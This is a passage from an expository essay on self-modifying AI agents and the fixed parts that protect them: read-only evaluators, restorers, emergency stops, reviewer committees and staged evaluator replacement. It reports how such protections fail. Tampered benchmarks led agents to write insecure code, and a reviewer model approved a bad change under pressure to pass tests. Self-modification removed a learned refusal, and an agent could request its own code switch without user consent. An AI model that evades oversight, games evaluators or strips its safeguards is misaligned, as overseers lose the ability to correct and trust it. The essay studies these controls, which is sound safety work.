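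The algorithm undoes B even though the learner was still earning more than it did at the beginning. The algorithm can also undo a good change along with a bad one. If the learner had earned nothing while B was in force, the average since step 100 would have been 0.1, the same as the average since the start, and the algorithm would have undone A too. Schmidhuber and colleagues deliberately count later reward when judging an earlier change, because an early change can prepare for later ones.

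In one version, the learner makes the changes itself. Its policy is a table of probabilities for choosing each instruction of a small programming language, and one of these instructions raises a chosen probability. Most of the others calculate with a separate set of stored numbers. No instruction can write to the stack, so the protection holds whichever instructions the learner runs. No probability can fall below 0.1%, so the learner never entirely loses the instruction that makes changes, whereas some runs of Gödel Agent ended after a bad edit to its improvement module.

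The learner can influence when evaluations happen, which can postpone a correction. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this influence as an advantage, because the learner can learn to wait until its reward statistics are reliable. In the self-changing version, an evaluation comes only after a certain number of nonzero rewards, so the main danger is a change that cuts off nearly all reward.

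That version learned to calculate a series of formulas, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. It needed about 100 million trials, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ for the last formula alone. The learner made roughly 500,000 changes, of which only about 200 were still in force at the end. The experiment does not show how much the undoing helped, because the gradual increase in difficulty also made learning much easier.

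A maze experiment is better evidence, because Schmidhuber and colleagues ran the same learner with and without the undoing algorithm. A fixed rule adjusted the learner's probabilities each time it found a goal, and the set of goals grew harder over 40 rounds. With the best learning rate for each version, the learner needed 873,000 steps with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. The learner also solved all the tasks at every learning rate the researchers tried when it used the algorithm, but only at low rates when it didn't. Because the learner could not edit the rule that changed it, the result supports keeping a fixed record of past versions but is little evidence on whether protecting a modifier helps.

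The algorithm evaluates changes using only one history, so it can keep a useless change because of a lucky period. Undoing a change also restores only the policy, so it does not repair anything a robot broke while following a bad policy.

### Freezing programs that work

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, never needs to restore a successful program, because it never lets anything change one. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes a system that receives tasks one after another and searches for a program to solve each. It gives every candidate program a share of the search time equal to its probability. For each new task, it does the following:

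1. It spends up to half of the current time limit on programs that begin with the most recently frozen program and add new instructions to the end. It tests these on the new task only.
2. It spends up to the other half on fresh programs, stored after all the frozen code. If the aim is one program for every task, it tests these on all the tasks so far.
3. If neither search succeeds, it doubles the time limit and tries again.
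4. When a program succeeds, OOPS makes the memory that holds it read-only, permanently.

When OOPS extends a frozen program, it does not need to test the result on old tasks. It adds an instruction only when the running program requests one. The frozen program solved the old tasks without requesting any more, so the added instructions never run on those tasks. If the frozen code could change, OOPS would have to retest the old tasks after each edit.

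Later programs can still call frozen code, or copy it into writable memory, edit the copy and run the result. They can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow, which amounts to temporarily rewriting the search procedure. OOPS reverses such changes before it tests an alternative.

OOPS solved 60 tasks in about four days on a personal computer of the early 2000s. The first 30 tasks were to write n ones followed by n twos, for n from 1 to 30. It solved five of them by adding more and more clumsy code to its first solution, then found a new five-instruction program that worked for all 30.

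The other tasks were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time to another peg, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 discs. OOPS found a ten-instruction program that solved every version up to 30 discs. The first three instructions raised the probabilities of the instructions in the frozen program for ones and twos, which made the other seven about 1,000 times faster to find. Without solving the easier tasks first, OOPS could not get past three discs in a week.

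The Hanoi program used the frozen program only as a guide to which instructions were worth trying, and did not call it or edit a copy of it. So the experiment shows that keeping old solutions is useful, but an editable store might have worked just as well if nothing had damaged it. Schmidhuber also expects useful pieces to become harder to find as the frozen code accumulates.

### A proof checker outside the agent

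*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents with a fixed evaluator. The agents' code runs in isolated processes on a copy of the editable files. A fixed runtime checks the proofs and ignores an agent's report of success. It rejects both Lean's placeholders for missing steps and commands that could replace the theorem with an unrelated one. If the runtime detects a change to its own files, it reverses or rejects the change and records it. These protections are in the runtime's code, so they do not depend on the instructions in an agent's prompt.

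Some agents came to favour native_decide, a Lean method that proves a statement by running compiled code. The trusted part of this system therefore includes Lean's compiler as well as the small core that checks ordinary proofs.

The agents' results affect which problems they face next, but fixed rules limit that influence. A problem leaves the set only if every agent tested in that generation solved it, and at most six leave at a time. The replacements come from an existing pool, so an agent cannot make its test easier by writing its own problems.

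After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 separate test problems, up from 12.7% for the initial agent. In a second run, whose practice problems never changed, the best agent tested solved 32.0%. The paper attributes the difference to the changing problems, but luck may explain part of it, because the researchers ran each version only once. By generation 2, when the practice problems in the first run had barely become harder, that run had already produced an agent that solved 38.9%.

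Neither run was compared with one in which the agent could edit the checker, so the results show that agents can improve a lot under a fixed checker, but not how much worse they would have done without it. The agents are also still far from the best results. A system with a workflow designed by people, running on a different model, solved 99.2% of the same test set.

### Replacing an agent's code from outside

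In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a deployed agent change its own scaffold. They tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. MOSS collects conversations in which the agent did badly. A separate coding agent diagnoses the problem, plans a fix and writes the code, and both the plan and the code are reviewed. MOSS then builds the new version and runs it on the failed tasks in temporary containers, isolated from the live one. If the results are good enough, MOSS asks the user for permission to install it.

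A program called the host-daemon, which runs outside the agent's container, restarts the container with the new version and checks it every 5 seconds for up to 90 seconds. The new version must pass three checks in a row, which confirm that it is running, has recently sent a signal and answers two status commands. Otherwise, the daemon restores the last version known to work. It looks up that version in a separate record, so a faulty request from the agent's side can't trap the system in a loop of failed restorations.

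The code that restores the agent is outside it, but the requirement for user consent looks weaker, because the agent can run the command that requests the switch with its own tools. A written document explains the rules for using that command, and as Cai and colleagues describe the system, asking the user first seems to depend at least partly on the agent following those rules. The coding agent also runs on the host, alongside the daemon, so the daemon's safety depends on how strictly the host limits what that agent can edit.

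In the test, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round. The fix added 177 lines to the scaffold and left the language model unchanged. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. MOSS had been asked to fix these same four tasks, only one of them averaged above the pass mark of 0.75, and the researchers did not report whether the agent got worse at anything else. They also automated approval at the consent step.

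The health checks can detect a version that crashes or stops responding, but a version that gives wrong answers could pass all of them. Restoring the old code would not necessarily undo the bad version's effects. The agent's memory and settings are stored outside the container so that they survive a switch, so anything the bad version writes there will survive too.

### Principles, reviews and an emergency stop

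Ouroboros, a coding agent that can edit its own tools, prompts and core code, combines more kinds of protection than the Lean agents or MOSS. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (*Ouroboros*, 2026) give it a written "constitution" whose first five principles it cannot delete. The agent loads the full text for every task. One principle permits it to rewrite its own code, and another requires it to accept shutdown, rollback and replacement by its operator.

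The agent's ordinary writing tools block edits to the files that govern it. Several language models review each proposed change to the agent's code against the constitution before the agent can adopt it. The system records a fingerprint of the proposed code before the review and checks it afterwards, so the agent cannot get approval for one change and adopt another.

The strength of these protections varies:

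- The emergency stop is outside the agent. A supervising program handles the command before the agent receives it, and ends all the agent's processes.
- The spending limit is also outside, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise it.
- The write guards and reviews are enforced by code, but they depend on settings that the owner chooses. One mode lets the agent edit protected files if the change passes review, and another skips the review of how a change fits the whole codebase.
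- The principles are text. The system can protect the words from editing and show them to the reviewers, but it cannot make a model follow them.

The longest-running public copy, called Hope, had been operating for 161 days by August 6, 2026. It had adopted 1,085 changes to its code and had written about 94% of them itself. Recently, the reviews had blocked 63.5% of its attempted changes. The reviews are therefore not a formality, but their accuracy is unknown because nobody has reported how many of the blocked changes were harmless or how many of the accepted ones were faulty. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots.

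They recorded no case in which Hope resisted a shutdown. At one point, a deletion removed nearly all of a working copy of the code, including changes the agent had not yet saved to its version history. This triggered an existing rescue mechanism, and the operator then reset the system. The incident suggests that recovery code is worth having even when reviews are strict, since reviewing finished changes can't prevent damage to unfinished ones.

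Ouroboros also did very well on benchmarks, including a score of 87% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The researchers ran these tests on a frozen version with self-modification turned off, so the scores measure how good the code was at that point, not whether the protections would keep it good.

### What a fixed restorer is worth

A fixed restorer can be very valuable, even if it does nothing to make the rewrites safer. Suppose a program does one step of work, rewrites itself and repeats. Each rewrite fails with probability e, and the restorer then takes r steps to get the program working again. For every step of work, the program loses er steps to recovery on average, so the share of time it spends working is

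1/(1 + er)

If e is 0.01 and r is 5, this is 1/1.05, or about 95%, however long the program runs. Without a restorer, the same risk would probably destroy the program within 100 rewrites.

| Risk per rewrite | Working share if recovery takes 5 steps | If recovery takes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 9% |
| 1% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 91% |

Fast recovery can therefore make up for fairly risky rewrites. Rewriting less often also helps. If the program does 100 steps of work between rewrites, the share becomes 100/(100 + er), which is 99.95% for the same e and r.

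The formula assumes that the restorer detects every failure immediately, has a good version to return to and cannot be damaged itself. Detection is probably the hardest of these. Suppose the restorer misses one failure in 20, and each missed failure wastes 1,000 steps before someone notices it. With a 1% risk per rewrite and five steps to recover from each detected failure, the average loss rises from 0.05 steps per rewrite to about 0.55, more than 90% of it from missed failures. The working share falls from 95% to 65%.

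If nobody ever notices the missed failures, the risk accumulates. At 0.05% per rewrite, the program has only a 61% chance of avoiding a hidden failure over 1,000 rewrites. A restorer that detected only crashes might have recovered the Gödel Agent trials that ended unexpectedly, but not those that kept running and finished with a worse policy.

Saved copies can also contain a hidden fault. EDSAC's switches always supplied the same original orders, but a restorer that loads the latest accepted version may load one that was already faulty when it was accepted. Keeping several old versions, including the first, is safer.

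### The same words with a different model

A fixed document can have a different effect when the model that reads it changes. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that if Ouroboros switches to another model or provider, what it refuses to do can change, even though nothing looks different to the person giving it tasks. They therefore treat the choice of model as a setting to audit, not as an ordinary decision for the agent.

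A write guard cannot detect this problem, because the protected file is unchanged. The agent may also rewrite its prompts and its description of its identity, which shape its behaviour along with the principles. So its interpretation of the principles could shift even if the model stayed the same. The problem is more direct when a model trains itself. In one of Irregular's demonstrations, self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned.

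One precaution would be to run the same set of difficult cases after every change of model or prompt and compare the agent's decisions with its earlier ones. This would add a fixed test to the fixed text, but it would reveal only changes that affect decisions in those cases.

### A sound evaluator with bad tests

An evaluator that nobody can edit may still receive bad tests. Roesner and Kohno reported in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026) that tampered benchmarks could corrupt self-modifying coding agents. Later versions of three research agents wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks outside the benchmark. One of the three did so only after the researchers had altered its own instructions, so that case does not show that an outsider could have caused it.

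After more rounds of self-improvement on either clean tests or a general security benchmark, all three agents still produced insecure code in at least 27 of 30 answers. Tests designed with knowledge of the particular fault reduced this to 8 of 30 for one agent and to none for the other two, but the faulty part disappeared completely from only one agent.

Roesner and Kohno suggest several defences:

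- Check both the benchmarks and the resulting agents with ordinary security tools, and have people supervise the process.
- Add trusted tests that reward properties the agent should keep, such as writing secure code.
- Direct self-improvement towards general skills instead of particular tests, and mention security explicitly.
- Give a security reviewer a veto that high test scores cannot override.

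In a weaker version of the veto, a language model was added to one agent's review committee and told to reject insecure proposals. It approved a bad change in the first round, partly because the agent would otherwise have failed the tests. In the next round it refused, and the resulting version of the agent gave only safe answers. A fixed reviewer can therefore still give way to pressure to pass the tests.

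Restoring a version saved before the bad tests should remove the contamination, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. But this requires someone to notice the problem and work out when it began, and a version from before then must still be available.

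## What does a program lose when part of its code is fixed?

On most machines with enough memory, a program can still compute everything it could before part of its code was fixed. It may run more slowly, but the slowdown has a limit. It may also permanently lose the ability to repair some of its mistakes.

### A fixed interpreter can run any program

Suppose a self-modifying program P normally runs directly on the machine. A designer could instead store P as data and run it with a fixed interpreter, like the one in the protected area of the richer toy machine. This interpreter makes every change that P's instructions specify, and it stores P's pointer as data too.

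If P overwrites one of its instructions, the interpreter changes the corresponding number in its data and reads the new number when P's pointer reaches it. After each of P's instructions, P's cells hold what they would if P were running directly, so P produces the same output. The interpreter's instructions never change, and the same interpreter works for every P. An agent that rewrites its Python code works in much the same way, because it runs on a Python interpreter that it normally doesn't change.

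The interpreter does need a way to read a cell whose number it has calculated. The original toy machine has none, because each COPY instruction contains the numbers of the cells it uses. A fixed program with 20 COPY instructions can use at most 40 cells as data, however large the memory is. A self-modifying program can use more by increasing the addresses in its instructions, as Wilkes's squares program did. Fixing the code therefore reduces what a program can do on such a machine. Index registers removed this limitation from real computers.

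### Reiter's theorem

In *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter assumed that self-modification cannot enlarge the set of computable functions, but asked whether it lets a program follow patterns of steps that a fixed program cannot.

Reiter's model uses program schemata, which are flowcharts whose operations (A, B and so on) and yes-or-no tests (p, q and so on) have names but no particular meaning. A self-modifying schema can also replace an operation elsewhere in the flowchart or change where a jump leads. He proved that every such schema has an equivalent fixed schema that performs the same operations and tests in the same order.

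The proof tracks the schema's state, meaning the current version of each part that can change. The number of states is finite because the schema contains all the possible replacements from the start. Reiter's method makes a separate copy of each instruction for each state in which the program can reach it. It then deletes the instructions that make modifications, since each copy already corresponds to one state.

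For example, if three of a schema's ten instructions can each take two forms, the schema has 2³ = 8 possible states, and copying each instruction for each state produces at most 80 copies. A fixed program could instead use three on-off switches and check the relevant one whenever it reaches one of those three instructions.

The result still holds if the schema can replace tests, erase instructions or create new ones that it specifies in advance. It fails if the schema can grow without limit. In Reiter's example, a program keeps checking test q. Each time the answer is yes, it adds another "do A" instruction to a chain that starts with one. When the answer is no, it runs the chain and halts. After three yeses, it does A four times. No fixed schema can match this for every number of yeses, because a finite flowchart without data can only count up to a fixed limit.

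An ordinary fixed program can do the same job by adding 1 to a counter at each yes. The growing schema uses its own code as memory because it has no other memory. So Reiter's exception doesn't justify letting a program rewrite its code if it already has enough memory for data.

### Ten steps for one

If the interpreter needs ten steps for each of P's, a job of one million steps takes ten million.

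If an interpreter lets P find a better method, the time saved can easily outweigh the slowdown from interpretation. Suppose P has to find duplicates in a list of a million items. Comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while sorting the list and then comparing neighbours takes about 21 million. If a comparison takes one step when run directly and ten when interpreted, the better method takes about 210 million steps in the interpreter, which is more than 2,000 times faster than running the worse method directly.

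The same argument limits how much speed a program can gain by modifying itself. If a self-modifying program finishes in t steps, the fixed interpreter can run it in 10t steps, so every self-modifying program on this machine has a fixed equivalent that takes at most ten times as many steps. Theorists call a machine that keeps code and data in one freely addressable memory a random access stored program machine. *Computational complexity of random access stored program machines* (Hartmanis, 1971) is an early study of how long computations take on such machines.

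The gain from rewriting code may be much smaller than the limit. Suppose a loop has five instructions, one of which checks a setting that never changes during the run. A million passes take five million steps. A program that first rewrites the loop without the check needs just over four million, a saving of about 20%.

Only the editable code needs interpreting. If it accounts for a tenth of the work and interpreting makes it ten times slower, the whole job takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as long. Hardware that blocks writes to protected addresses can avoid this slowdown, because it lets the editable code run directly. The slowdown would hardly affect an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model.

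### Why a fixed core does not make behaviour safe

The interpreter preserves everything P can do because it can run every program, including ones that delete the user's files or copy themselves until memory runs out. It survives P's mistakes and could restart P from a saved copy, but it doesn't prevent the mistakes.

Fixed code that prevents an action limits what P can do. An interpreter that never deletes files protects the user's documents, but it also stops P from deleting its own old checkpoints before they fill the disk. A more precise rule could allow P to delete only files it created, but the designer would then have to get more complicated fixed code right.

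### Mistakes that no update can repair

In 2019 a security researcher disclosed a flaw in the read-only startup code of several generations of iPhone. This code is built into the chip and runs before anything else. Because it was read-only, attackers could not replace it, but Apple could not repair it with a software update either. Apple could correct the flaw only in later chips, so it remained in phones that people already owned.

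Fixed code is usually fixed only for the running program. The program's owners can still replace it by installing a new version. This lets them repair the code, but they must also protect the update process, since anyone who gains control of it can change the fixed code.

Permanent code should be short. Suppose programmers leave an average of one serious flaw in every 1,000 lines, scattered at random. A 100-line core then has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a 5,000-line core has less than a 1% chance.

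If too much of a program's code is fixed, the program can also lose the ability to repair itself. If an agent's scaffold sends messages to the wrong place or runs steps in the wrong order, better prompts will not correct the fault. Cai and colleagues gave MOSS access to the scaffold for this reason.

### Three agents with different fixed parts

Three related systems give some evidence of what AI agents gain when more of their code is editable. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that edit their own tools and workflow. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also makes the procedure for improving the agents editable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) allows the evaluator to change as well, but only at set points.

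| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Instructions for proposing changes | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Replaceable between stages |
| Rule for choosing which agent to modify | Fixed | Fixed, except in one side experiment | Fixed |
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

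### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. A fixed outer program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores and few working children improve an agent's chances, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. This copy is the child.
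3. The outer program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the outer program discards it.

An agent that destroys its own ability to make edits does little harm, because it has no descendants and its parent is still in the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had changed their own code to include more precise editing tools and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The changes found on SWE-bench also worked with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the initial agent's code and 59.5% with the best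 agent's.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the initial agent made all the changes, so the modifier never improved. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. The Gödel Agent experiments lacked this kind of comparison. The result suggests that a program improves less when its modifier is read-only. But the fixed modifier was the most basic agent in the experiment, and a better one might have kept making progress for longer.

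Another version had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. A bad change then made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents but were ancestors of an agent that beat all its predecessors. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both. The fixed archive let the agents experiment more freely because a failed experiment could not destroy earlier work.

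For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent program follows fixed instructions for analysing its results and proposing a change. These instructions were designed for coding, where a program that gets better at the task also gets better at rewriting itself. A program that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at programming, so the same method may fail on other tasks.

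A hyperagent combines an agent that does the task with a modifier that can rewrite both of them. The initial modifier's main instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase. Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised with a walking task, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each method had five runs of 100 rounds, and these are the median test scores:

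| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| The same, with the initial modifier fixed | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with coding instructions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with instructions that people adapted to the tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The zeros for paper review make the benefit look larger than it is. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, although the language model could judge papers. The typical run with a fixed modifier never corrected the format, which shows how crude that modifier was. An editable modifier could work without human engineering on these tasks, but its advantage over a fixed set of instructions that people had carefully adapted was not statistically significant.

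Hyperagents had no clear advantage in coding over the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose fixed instructions already suited the task. Their median score on the full Polyglot set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result.

Each method in the experiments had the same number of rounds, but not the same amount of computing. An evolved agent could call the language model more often within a round, so extra computing may explain some of the gains. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing updated and frozen agents under matched conditions and reporting what got worse as well as what improved.

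### Freezing a modifier after it has learned

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the modifiers had learned anything general. They gave hyperagents from the paper and robot runs a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They kept the modifier read-only throughout and varied which parts came from the earlier runs.

| Part carried over | Median gain in score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
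| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Modifier only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the modifier, even though it could no longer change. In separate runs where a transferred modifier stayed editable for 200 rounds, the median final score was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.63 that the read-only version reached in 50 rounds. The researchers did not design the two experiments for this comparison. Still, it may be possible to let a modifier improve under supervision, then freeze it and keep most of the benefit.

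The modifiers had added records of past scores and notes about what had worked. Some of their additions were for repair. One agent, for example, was accepting 99% of papers and judging only 49% correctly. The modifier's new code detected the imbalance, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. A fixed initial modifier could have made the same correction but could not have added a permanent check for the problem to its own procedure.

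Zhang and colleagues also let the agents edit the rule for choosing parents. The agents started with random choice and quickly wrote more sensible rules. The median score, averaged over the two tasks, was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the editable rule and 0.53 with a fixed rule written by people. None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign that fixing a well-designed rule held the agents back.

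### Changing the evaluator in stages

A fixed evaluator can stop being useful. In one test by Iacob and colleagues, a fixed AI reviewer eventually accepted all 75 validation papers written by an agent, although conferences had accepted only half of the human-written papers in the reviewer's data. Once every paper passes, the score no longer helps to tell a better writer from a worse one.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the agents rewrite evaluators, but controls when a new one takes over:

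1. During each stage, one read-only evaluator judges the agents' work.
2. Meanwhile, the system produces other evaluators and tests them on fixed examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the stage, the evaluator with the best result takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. If there is a new evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents and all other test results.

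Without the deletion, the system would compare agents by a mixture of two standards. In a test without it, outdated scores built up until the system stopped replacing evaluators.

The system compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the fifth percentile of a probability distribution based on their results. An evaluator that is right on 75 of 100 examples has an estimate of about 67%, while one that is right on 8 of 10 has an estimate of about 53%. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within η of an evaluator's true accuracy on the fixed examples, a replacement can lower that accuracy by at most 2η. If estimates can be off by up to 3 percentage points, a replacement could be up to 6 points less accurate.

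On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a similar system with a fixed evaluator. The difference is only two tasks, and better judgement by the evolved code reviewers probably doesn't explain it. Every reviewer before the last one accepted at least 82% of the code changes that failed the tests, and the winning agent appeared well before the last reviewer took over. Working on the reviewer may have helped in another way, since the first change leading to the winning agent also rewrote the coding agent's instructions.

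The evidence from proof writing is also uncertain. Agents from the full system averaged 3.60 points out of 7, while two versions that never replaced the evaluator averaged 3.05 and 2.64, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the full system's papers and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator system, for about the same search cost. However, one of the four reviewers came from the full system, and no human experts judged the papers.

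Replacing the evaluator helps more clearly when the fixed examples leave something out. The paper-review examples were all human-written, so a reviewer could do well on them and still favour AI-written text. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate for human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind.

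With the correction, the new reviewer agreed with only 80% of the conference decisions, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator system. The reward also relied on the assumption that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, which nobody had checked.

The fixed examples remain the final standard for most of these replacements. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that poor or biased examples can mislead evaluators over many stages, while good ones limit evaluators to the judgements the examples contain. The agents cannot correct a wrong label in those examples, however much of their own code they can rewrite, so someone outside the system has to do it.
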